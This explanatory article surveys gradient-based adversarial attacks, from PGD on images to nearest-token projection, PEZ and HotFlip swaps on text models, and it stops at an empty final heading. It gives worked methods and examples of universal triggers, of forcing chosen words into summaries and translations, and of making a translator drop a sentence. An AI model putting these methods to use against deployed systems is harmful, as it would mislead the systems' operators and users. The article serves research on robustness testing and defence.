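# Projected gradient descent and HotFlip-style token swaps for adversarial text

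## How does projected gradient descent work on images, and what changes with text?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find one for images. It moves every pixel a small distance in the direction that helps the attacker, brings back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original, and repeats. For text, HotFlip (2017) uses the gradient only to estimate how each possible character or word replacement would change the model's output, then makes the replacement with the best estimate. PGD can also run on text, but it needs an extra step to turn the result back into words. Wallace, Feng and colleagues tried both approaches in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) and reported that HotFlip's linear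 estimate converged faster. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for optimising language-model prompts, uses the same estimate, according to *ADAPT* (2026).

### The attacker's loss

Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients through it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. It also gives the main reason for studying such a well-informed attacker, which is to test a system against the worst case.

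Let $x$ be the input and $\tilde y$ the output the attacker wants. The loss $L(x)$ is a number that is small when the model favours $\tilde y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x) = -\log p(\tilde y \mid x)$. If the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and if it gives 0.9 the loss is about 0.1. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each number in the input, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number grows. Training uses the same calculus, but there the engineer holds the data fixed and differentiates with respect to the parameters. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. For a small change $\delta$,

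$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)^{\top}\delta .$$

In the formulas below, the attacker *minimises* the loss of the output it wants. Much of the literature instead maximises the loss of the correct label, so its formulas have a plus sign where these have a minus. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions. When an attacker wants any wrong answer at all, $L$ can stand for minus the loss of the correct label, and the formulas stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that with only two labels, aiming for any wrong answer is the same as aiming for a particular one. The two aims differ when there are more labels, because an attack that only drives a picture away from "panda" could lead to any of the others.

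### PGD on three pixels

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker may change each pixel of the original image $x^0$ by at most $\varepsilon$, a limit that the literature writes as $\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The permitted images then fill a small solid box around $x^0$, with one dimension per pixel. Call it $S$. One PGD update with step size $\alpha$ is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\!\left(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t)\big)\right),$$

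where $\Pi_S$, the projection, moves a point to the nearest point of $S$. For a box this is as easy as projections get: clip each pixel separately to its permitted range.

Take three pixels, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.02$ and invented gradients.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Gradient there | 0.8 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| After the first step | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
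| Gradient at the new point | 0.6 | 0.05 | −1.9 |
| After the second step, before projection | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| After projection | 0.47 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The first step stays inside the box, so the projection changes nothing. The second step takes pixel 1 to 0.46, which is 0.04 from its original value, so the projection returns it to 0.47. The second step also takes pixel 3 above 1.00, the value for white, and the projection returns it to 1.00. Pixel 2's gradient switches sign between the steps, so the second step returns it to its original value.

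The step uses only the sign of the gradient, even though pixel 3 matters 25 times as much as pixel 2 in the first row of gradients, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were exactly linear, the best attack would change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, with $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, where $g$ is the gradient, and the loss would fall by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. This is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It is PGD with one step, started at the original image, with $\alpha = \varepsilon$. On the three pixels above it gives 0.47, 0.23 and (after clipping) 1.00.

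Goodfellow and colleagues use the sum in that formula to explain why such tiny changes work. With $n$ pixels and an average gradient size of $m$, the effect is $\varepsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only $\varepsilon$. The sign method is exact for logistic regression, and with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ they used it to raise a logistic regression classifier's error from 1.6% to 99% at telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

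A deep network's loss is not linear across the whole box, so a gradient measured at the original image becomes less accurate as the image changes. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated sign steps when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took up the method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be using only gradients, and they based a training method on that argument. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of five images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This remains a conjecture, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where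 gradient-based methods would not find them.

Their training method puts the attack inside the learning problem. In their notation, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss of the correct label $y$, the engineer looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss on the images it finds. One network was trained this way on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, using seven PGD steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Projection is needed here too, because seven steps of 2 could change a pixel by 14. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of untouched images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the fast gradient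 sign method, which takes a single step, would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten points compared with twenty PGD steps.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats PGD as the reference attack under a per-pixel limit. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) uses typical PGD settings of twenty steps, each a quarter of $\varepsilon$, with three random starts. Durgule also notes that AutoAttack, a stricter set of attacks, has since lowered the scores of many models that had seemed robust.

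### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

A text model first splits its input into tokens, each of which is a character, a word or a piece of a word. Its vocabulary $V$ is the fixed list of tokens the model can use. A one-hot vector represents a token as $|V|$ numbers, with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The model's embedding matrix $E$ has one row of $d$ real numbers for each token, and the model replaces each input token with its row, called the token's embedding.

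Suppose the whole vocabulary is "good", "fine" and "dull", with embeddings (0.9, 0.4), (0.5, 0.7) and (−0.6, 0.2). The one-hot vector for "fine" is $u = (0, 1, 0)$, and multiplying it by the matrix picks out the second row:

$$e = u^{\top}E = (0.5,\ 0.7).$$

Software usually skips the multiplication and simply fetches row 2. The result is identical, but *ADAPT* notes a difference that matters to an attacker: fetching by index has no derivative, whereas the multiplication has one. By the chain rule,

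$$\nabla_u L = E\,\nabla_e L ,$$

so one backward pass gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, including all those that are not in the text. HotFlip builds its linearised swaps from these numbers.

Everything after the embedding lookup is continuous arithmetic, so PGD can run on the embeddings. For example, moving the vector for "fine" by 0.02 in each coordinate might give (0.48, 0.72). The loss falls, but no row of the embedding matrix equals (0.48, 0.72), so there is no word to type. Miyato and colleagues trained text classifiers on such perturbations in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), and acknowledged that the perturbed embedding "does not map to any word". They therefore proposed the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence against attackers.

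### A finite set of points

Stored images are discrete, as text is, but their pixel levels are so closely spaced compared with the permitted change that treating them as continuous makes almost no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range. An attacker who computes a pixel value of 0.4712 therefore has to round it, but rounding moves the pixel by at most half a level, and the CIFAR10 experiments allowed a change of 8 levels.

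Word embeddings don't form such a grid. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem for a film-review classifier with a 10,000-word vocabulary, in which each word has 128 coordinates. A grid with two values per coordinate would have $2^{128}$ points, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, but the vocabulary occupies only 10,000 points in that space. An image attack may use any point in a box, including the midpoint between any two permitted images. A text attack may use only the rows of $E$ at each position, which gives $|V|^n$ isolated points for a text of $n$ tokens, and the midpoint between two word embeddings generally doesn't correspond to a word.

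*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how small language models respond when each embedding coordinate may move by 0.001 to 0.002. It put movements of that size at 3–7% of the nearest token swap, so even the closest other token was roughly fourteen or more such movements away. To land on that token, a gradient step would also have to point exactly at it in every coordinate, and nothing makes the gradient point at a token.

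Two attempts to improve prompts by adjusting their embeddings show the result in practice. In *EmbedGrad* (2025), every optimised embedding was still closest to the token it started from. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), the optimised embeddings made a model's output less toxic but decoded to the original prompt in every trial. The model therefore responds to changes in the embeddings that disappear in the conversion back to text. Neither project was trying to reach new words, and the second averaged at most about three steps per prompt, so these results are weak evidence about a long, aggressive descent, but they do show that an effect on the loss doesn't imply progress towards a different token.

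Some tokens do lie close together. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds short distances in the language model Qwen2.5-7B between pairs such as "hi" with and without a leading space. According to the paper, swapping such a pair hardly changes what the model does. The few tokens that are close enough to swap easily are therefore unlikely to help an attacker.

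With text, the gradient still indicates a direction. For a given position, Papernot and colleagues chose the dictionary word that best matched this direction, comparing the signs of the coordinates. Replacing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, made their classifier misclassify all 2,000 of its training reviews. One review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Later methods differ in when they consider real tokens. PGD with nearest-neighbour projection takes a continuous step first and then finds the closest token, while HotFlip scores actual tokens from the start.

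### Editing a text and finding a trigger

An attacker on text may be trying to do either of two things, and they make different demands on the search. One is to change a few tokens of a particular input. If $x^0$ is the original text and $r$ the number of changes allowed, the problem is

$$\min_{x}\; L(x) \quad \text{subject to } x \text{ differing from } x^0 \text{ in at most } r \text{ tokens.}$$

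The text attack limits the number of changes, whereas the image attack limits their size. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to a classifier of news stories. In a story about Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the classifier from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. A reader can still understand the story despite a typo like that. Replacing whole words is harder because it can change the correct answer along with the model's, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a new word only if it was close in meaning and the same part of speech, among other conditions. With one or two replacements, they fooled their word-level classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

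The other task is to find a universal trigger, a short token sequence that causes a chosen error when someone adds it to *any* input. Wallace and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{t_{\text{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L(\tilde y,\, f(t_{\text{adv}}; t))\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $t$ is a text drawn from a collection $\mathcal T$, $t_{\text{adv}}$ is the trigger placed in front of it, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss for the target $\tilde y$. In practice the search averages the loss and its gradient over a batch of texts. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. An attacker needs the model's gradients to find such a phrase, but anyone can use it afterwards.

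A trigger has no original wording to stay close to. It can start as "the the the" and end as nonsense, although *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) observes that simple checks easily detect such ungrammatical strings. Having so few constraints makes triggers useful for comparing search methods. When an edit to a given review fails, the search may have been poor, or there may have been no permitted synonym that would work. Wallace and colleagues barred obvious sentiment words from their film-review triggers but allowed almost any other sequence of real tokens, so the loss a trigger reaches depends much more directly on how well the method searched.

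## How is a gradient step in embedding space turned back into a token?

The most direct method is to take the gradient step and then replace the result with the nearest token. If position $i$ of the text holds a token with embedding $e_i$, PGD with nearest-neighbour projection repeats four operations:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient $g_i = \nabla_{e_i} L$.
2. Move the embedding against the gradient, to the point $z_i = e_i - \alpha g_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
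3. Compare $z_i$ with every row of the embedding matrix $E$ and find the closest.
4. Put that token into the text, so that its row becomes the new $e_i$.

As one formula, with $e'$ ranging over the rows of $E$,

$$e_i \leftarrow \arg\min_{e'} \big\| e' - (e_i - \alpha g_i) \big\| .$$

This is the image update with the set of token embeddings in place of the box $S$. The step follows the raw gradient instead of its sign because no limit applies to each coordinate separately. An image step often ends inside the box, where projection doesn't change it, but a text step almost always ends between tokens and has to be projected to the nearest one, which may be the token it started from. If the attacker controls several positions, one backward pass computes the gradients for all of them, and each position is then projected separately.

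### Which token is nearest, and what finding it costs

The vocabulary is again "good" at (0.9, 0.4), "fine" at (0.5, 0.7) and "dull" at (−0.6, 0.2). The text contains "fine", the attacker wants a negative verdict, and the gradient, again invented, is (1.0, 0.2). The table omits "good" because it is never the closest word here.

| Step size | New point | Distance to "fine" | Distance to "dull" | Cosine with "fine" | Cosine with "dull" |
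|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.30, 0.66) | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| 0.65 | (−0.15, 0.57) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (−0.50, 0.50) | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

With a step size of 0.2 the search returns "fine", and nothing has changed. With a step size of 1 it returns "dull". At 0.65 the answer depends on how the attacker measures closeness. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, selects "dull", while cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, keeps "fine". The relation between the two measures is

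$$\|e'-z\|^2 = \|e'\|^2 + \|z\|^2 - 2\,\|e'\|\,\|z\|\cos(e',z).$$

The length of $z$ is the same for every candidate, so the two measures can disagree only when the embeddings differ in length. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that for vectors scaled to length 1, a limit on one measure is equivalent to a limit on the other. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reads continuous prompts as words using a third measure, the highest dot product, which favours long embeddings. For example, when $z$ is exactly at "fine", "fine" scores 0.74 and "good" scores 0.73, although "good" is half a unit away.

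The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine seems to matter little. *LLM as a Complementary Optimizer to Gradient Descent* (2024) tried both in a method that tunes prompts for image classification. Euclidean distance scored higher on satellite images (71.39 against 71.36) and textures (56.70 against 56.19), while cosine scored higher on flowers (87.09 against 86.64). These results cover only one method and three datasets.

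The formula above also shows how much computation the search needs. The attacker can compute the lengths of all the embeddings in advance, and each projection then takes one dot product per vocabulary entry. HotFlip's scoring needs the same $|V|$ products of $d$-dimensional vectors, and Wallace and colleagues found that these took less computation than a forward pass for every model they considered. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, an attack on translation and summarisation models, nevertheless called the projection the bottleneck of their method. The amount of computation depends heavily on vocabulary size. Papernot and colleagues' film-review classifier has 10,000 words with 128 coordinates each, which requires 1.28 million multiplications per position. Some attacks instead search tables of pre-trained word vectors, which can hold millions of words. With 300 coordinates per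 word, each million words adds 300 million multiplications. Cheng and colleagues suggest using approximate nearest-neighbour search to speed up the projection.

### From matching signs to projecting at every step

The earliest version has no step size at all. Papernot and colleagues computed the Jacobian, which here means the derivatives of the current class's score with respect to each word's embedding. Writing $J_i$ for the derivatives at position $i$, they replaced the word there with the one that minimises

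$$\big\| \mathrm{sign}(e_i - e') - \mathrm{sign}(J_i) \big\| .$$

The difference is $e_i - e'$ rather than $e' - e_i$ because the attacker wants to lower the score. With the example's gradient of (1.0, 0.2), the rule searches for a word whose coordinates are both lower than those of "fine". "Dull" qualifies, and it would still qualify if it were ten times as far away. The rule therefore can't fail because a step is too short, but it gives equal weight to coordinates with tiny and large derivatives, and it has no preference for nearby words. The printed algorithm also computes the Jacobian at the original review and doesn't recompute it as words change.

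The rule fooled an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, on every training review. The LSTM had classified all of those reviews correctly before the attack, but its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%. Papernot and colleagues didn't compare their rule with another way of choosing replacements, such as random words, so the experiment can't show how much the sign matching contributed.

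In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (2018), Gong, Wang and colleagues ran an existing image attack on the embeddings, then searched for the nearest words. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it, noting that it lacked crucial details, but others adopted the method. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) uses three versions of it as benchmark attacks. One follows the sign of the gradient, one follows the gradient itself, and the third uses DeepFool, an image attack that searches for the best direction to perturb the input.

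Gong and colleagues reported adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) argues that the method treats all words as equally vulnerable and replaces them all with neighbours, producing "word-salad outputs". Both descriptions can be true, depending on the step size. After a small step most words project back to themselves, and after a large one nearly all change, so the attacker can't control the number of edits separately. *Elephant in the Room* describes a later variant that does control it, by making the proposed replacements one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable positions.

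Cheng and colleagues tried to make a summarisation model include chosen keywords in its summary of a news sentence. When they optimised the embeddings freely and projected only once, at the end, the attack failed on all 100 sentences they tested. They attribute this to the continuous solution lying far from any word. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports the same difficulty in much newer reasoning models, where the nearest token is often so far from the optimised embedding that projecting onto it removes the effect.

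Cheng and colleagues therefore projected at every iteration and added two penalties to the loss. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the embedding $e_i$ of the original word at position $i$, their objective is

$$L(e+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{e'} \|e_i + \delta_i - e'\|_2 ,$$

with every $e_i + \delta_i$ required to be the embedding of a real word. The first penalty, called group lasso, keeps the number of edits low. At each iteration it shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount and sets those already shorter than that to zero, which leaves the words at those positions unchanged. The second penalty grows with the distance to the nearest word, and so discourages the search from entering regions where there are none.

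With these changes the attack placed one chosen keyword in the summary for 99.8% of 1,000 sentences, changing 2.04 words on average. With three keywords the rate fell to 43.0%. To get "police arrest" into one summary, the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the model's summary began "north police arrest fourth winter". The contrast with the 100 failures is large, but Cheng and colleagues don't report separate success rates for the projection and the penalties, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from projecting more often.

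### Gradient projection for universal triggers

Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the basic loop to universal triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019). Their algorithm starts with random words and inserts them into a training text. It computes the gradient at each inserted word, takes a step, and replaces each resulting vector with the nearest word by cosine similarity. It then repeats the process on the next text, using the new words. A step size of 1 worked well for moving between words. The published algorithm uses one text per update, although they say that small modifications allow batches.

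Their main test used a classifier that sorts news stories into four categories. The table gives its percentage accuracy after the attacker inserts words at the beginning of every story. The mean-LSTM averages the network's outputs over all the words, and the bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions.

| Inserted words | LSTM | Mean-LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.42 | 92.80 | 93.23 |
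| 1 | 49.72 | 87.92 | 89.07 |
| 3 | 25.35 | 25.23 | 28.53 |
| 5 | 25.84 | 25.00 | 25.01 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in accuracy from 93% to 50% after inserting the single word "abandonware", is for the plain LSTM. One word lowered the other two networks' accuracy by only four or five percentage points. The plain LSTM's accuracy also fell much less with one word inserted at the end of the story (to 88.72%) or in the middle (to 92%). Three words brought all three networks close to 25%, the accuracy of a classifier that gives every story the same label. Here that label was science and technology, and the triggers are mostly technical terms such as "stellarators" and "virtualisation".

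Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%, so the gradient search clearly did better than chance. It is unknown how close its trigger came to the best possible one. An attacker could find the best single-word trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary, but Behjati and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Projecting onto a shorter list

An attacker who edits an existing text needs replacements that keep its meaning, and the token with the nearest embedding may not. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) restricts the nearest-neighbour search to a list prepared for each original word. The list can hold typos, synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, or words that the language model BERT represents similarly in similar contexts. In a review that mentions an "experienced sales rep", the allowed neighbours of "experienced" include "skilled" and "trained". Where "experienced"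 is a verb, they include "encountered". Replacing "experienced" with "skilled" in the sales rep review changed a classifier's rating from one star to five. Across a set of such reviews, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% while changing fewer than 5% of the words.

The projection itself can also produce a shorter list. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024), the attacker looks for one word to place between two sentences so that a translation system leaves out the second. After each gradient step, the attack collects the 20 tokens with the highest cosine similarity to the updated embedding and uses the one that a separate language model scores as most fluent. This follows the gradient less accurately but produces text that attracts less attention.

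### When the search stalls or cycles

In the three-word example, a step size of 0.2 returned the search to "fine" because the step didn't carry the embedding far enough across the gap between two tokens. For a fixed input, the search is then permanently stalled. The text hasn't changed, so the gradient is the same, and the next step ends at the same point and returns to the same word.

A larger step can cause a different failure, in which the search alternates between two words for as long as it runs. Suppose the step size is 1 and the search has moved from "fine" to "dull", where the gradient is (−1.2, −0.4). The next step goes to (0.6, 0.6), whose nearest word is "fine", and from there the search returns to "dull". This happens because the loss is lowest somewhere between the two words, so the gradient at each sends the search towards the other. An image attack would settle at that lowest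 point, but the text attack can't because there is no word there.

*Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) describes both failures and one remedy for them. The attack keeps a buffer of every sentence it has produced. After each gradient step it finds the nearest tokens, but it moves the embeddings onto them only if the resulting sentence is new. If the sentence is already in the buffer, the embeddings stay at the unprojected point and the next step starts from there, so several short steps can add up to reach a new token. The buffer doesn't help if the continuous search settles at a minimum whose nearest tokens form a sentence already in the buffer, so the attack also limits the number of iterations.

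The rest of the method resembles that of Cheng and colleagues, with the same penalty on the lengths of the changes. If an attack fails, the method tries again with a weaker penalty or with a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.15. Against a version of the language model GPT-2 trained to classify news, it reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 0.4%, and on restaurant and business reviews from 97.8% to 1.8%. Some of the successes are debatable. In one test, the model had to judge whether a text about an amphitheatre that "stages rock concerts" implies that most rock concerts take place there. Changing "most" to "many" moved the model's answer from "neutral" to "entailment", which is arguably the right answer to the new question. The published experiments vary the strength of the penalty but not the use of the buffer, so they don't show how often stalling or cycling would have stopped the attack without the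 buffer.

Behjati et al. and Sadrizadeh et al. both write the projection as the *minimum* of the cosine similarity, which would select the least similar token. Their explanations make clear that they mean the maximum, and *NMT-Obfuscator Attack* prints it correctly.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) recovers a prompt from a model's internal activations, one token at a time. After each gradient step, it tries the token whose embedding is nearest to the updated embedding by Euclidean distance, skipping any it has already tried at that position. The search therefore can't stall or cycle, and at worst it tries every token in the vocabulary once per position. This guarantee depends on being able to check each position separately. An attacker choosing $n$ tokens together would have to exclude whole sequences, of which there are $|V|^n$.

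### PEZ keeps a continuous copy

Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, observed that when the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned, embeddings that return to a token after every step can "become stagnant". Their method, PEZ, separates the point where it measures the gradient from the point that it moves. It keeps a continuous vector $p$ for each position and repeats

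$$p' = \Pi_E(p), \qquad p \leftarrow p - \alpha\, \nabla_{p'} L(p'),$$

where $\Pi_E$ finds the nearest token embedding. The model only ever receives $p'$, which is real text. The gradient measured there moves the continuous copy $p$, and the projection doesn't reset it. After the last step PEZ projects once more and returns the tokens.

PEZ adds up the steps that the basic loop discards, so the step size of 0.2 that stalled before can now change the token. With the same gradient, the copy starts at "fine" and moves to (0.3, 0.66), (0.1, 0.62) and (−0.1, 0.58). All three points are closest to "fine", so the model still receives "fine" and the gradient remains (1.0, 0.2). The fourth step reaches (−0.3, 0.54), which is closest to "dull", and the token changes.

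Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1. A small training step can't turn −1 into 1, so rounding the weight after every step would undo the change. Engineers therefore keep a real-valued copy of each weight, apply the steps to the copy, and round only when they run the network.

The step sizes in the paper's language-model experiments are consistent with this account. The experiments tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ, and 1, 3 and 10, values from earlier work, for two methods that project after every step. The first is the basic loop, which the paper calls AutoPrompt-SGD. PEZ matched it or did modestly better on the paper's benchmarks. The second, FluentPrompt, adds random noise to each step before projecting, so the same text can lead to different next texts. The step sizes that worked when projecting after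 every step also varied a great deal from model to model.

PEZ can still cycle between tokens. In the earlier example, where the gradients at "fine" and "dull" point towards each other, the copy crosses the boundary between the two words, receives a gradient that sends it back, and crosses again. Random batches of training texts and changes at other positions may break the cycle, but a long run can still end on a worse token than one it found earlier. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) deals with this by keeping the best prompt from a 3,000-step PEZ run instead of the last one.

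That paper describes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent, but ordinary PGD, as used on images, computes the gradient at the point where the step starts, while PEZ computes it at the nearest token. That token can be some distance away, so the direction that lowers the loss there may not lower it at the starting point. The advantage is that every gradient is computed on text an attacker could type. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still tries PEZ as an alternative to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the 2023 method built on HotFlip's estimate.

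## How does HotFlip choose which token to swap?

HotFlip only scores swaps from one real token to another, so it has no continuous point to project. The tokens in Ebrahimi and colleagues' main experiments are characters, because they designed HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time.

### A swap as a vector

Suppose position $i$ of the text holds token $a$, and the attacker is considering token $b$. In one-hot form, the swap subtracts 1 at $a$'s place in the vocabulary and adds 1 at $b$'s place:

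$$v = (0, \dots, -1, \dots, 1, \dots, 0).$$

The vector $v$ is zero at every other position of the text. Adding $v$ to the input gives exactly the one-hot encoding of the new text, so the result is always text the attacker can type.

Ebrahimi and colleagues write $J$ for the loss of the correct label, which the attacker wants to raise. The directional derivative of $J$ along $v$ is the rate at which $J$ changes as the input moves in that direction. Almost all of $v$ is zero, so only two entries of the gradient remain:

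$$\nabla_x J^{\top} v = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for token $b$ in the one-hot vector at position $i$. The swap moves the input by exactly one length of $v$, so the same number is the first-order estimate of $J(x+v) - J(x)$. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every token at every position. After that the attacker only has to subtract pairs of entries and find the largest difference.

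In terms of the attacker's loss $L = -J$, the largest estimated rise in $J$ is the largest estimated fall in $L$, and HotFlip's rule becomes

$$\arg\min_{i,\,b}\;\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}\right).$$

The rule also works for an attacker who wants a particular output, with $L$ as the loss of that output. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) used it this way in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* to force chosen words into translations. In one German sentence, they changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the man was a psychopath instead of a therapist in the English translation.

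### The same estimate from embeddings

Many later papers write the estimate with embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. Let $g = \nabla_{e_a} L$ be the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The one-hot gradient is $Eg$, so its entry for token $b$ is the dot product $e_b^{\top} g$, and

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = e_b^{\top} g - e_a^{\top} g = (e_b - e_a)^{\top} g .$$

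HotFlip scores each swap by taking the dot product of the change in embedding (new minus old) and the gradient of the loss with respect to the old embedding. Using one-hot token vectors and their gradient instead gives exactly the same score, because looking up an embedding is a linear operation.

In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the text contains "fine", at (0.5, 0.7), and the gradient of $L$ there is (1.0, 0.2).

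| Replacement | One-hot gradient entry | Entry minus that of "fine" | New embedding minus old | Dot product with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.98 | 0.34 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.34 |
| "fine" | 0.64 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "dull" | −0.56 | −1.20 | (−1.1, −0.5) | −1.20 |

HotFlip chooses "dull" and predicts that the loss will fall by 1.20. It has no step size to set. The current token always scores zero, so if every other token has a positive score, HotFlip predicts that any swap would raise the loss, which the attacker is trying to lower.

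When the attacker has already chosen the position, $e_a^{\top} g$ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking can omit it. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which searches for prompts that elicit knowledge from a language model, does this. It ranks candidates by the dot product of the new token's embedding with the gradient of a log-likelihood, and takes the highest scores because it aims to increase that log-likelihood.

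An attacker comparing swaps at different positions has to keep the old token's term. Suppose the best candidate at one position has a gradient entry of −0.9 and replaces a token whose entry is −0.8, while the best candidate at another position has an entry of −0.5 and replaces a token whose entry is 0.3. The first candidate has the lower entry, but its estimated reduction in the loss is only 0.1, against 0.8 for the second. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the full difference for this reason, choosing the position and the token together. It describes a defence that alters a model's written reasoning to make another model trained on it learn badly, so the loss to raise is the other model's test loss.

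The embedding form needs a fixed list of embeddings to search, which some models don't have for whole words. ELMo, for example, computes a word's vector from its characters and the surrounding words. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for examining language models, builds this list by running every word of a training set through ELMo and saving the features from the last layer that ignores context. HotFlip then searches those saved vectors, while the gradient still passes back through the layers that use context.

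### Insertions and deletions

Ebrahimi and colleagues' classifier stores each word in a row of $n$ character slots and pads the unused ones. Inserting a character shifts the later ones right, and deleting one shifts them left. HotFlip treats either edit as a series of swaps, one for each slot whose contents change.

In one of the paper's examples, changing "past" to "pas!t" takes a chain of two swaps. The fourth slot goes from "t" to "!", and the fifth from padding to "t". In another, changing "ships" to "hips" takes five swaps, because every remaining letter moves one slot left and the last slot becomes padding. The chain stops at the end of the word because the next word has its own row.

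The estimate for a chain is the sum of the estimates for its swaps, so long chains have an advantage because they add up more terms. To offset this, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the chain's vector. Each swap contributes one −1 and one +1, so the vector for a chain of $N$ swaps has length $\sqrt{2N}$. This divisor is 3.16 for the "hips" deletion and 1.41 for a single substitution, so the deletion needs a total about 2.2 times as large to rank equally. In their later work on translation, they tried two ways of normalising the vectors and found that it made little difference. They also added an operation that exchanges two neighbouring characters.

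### Combining several changes

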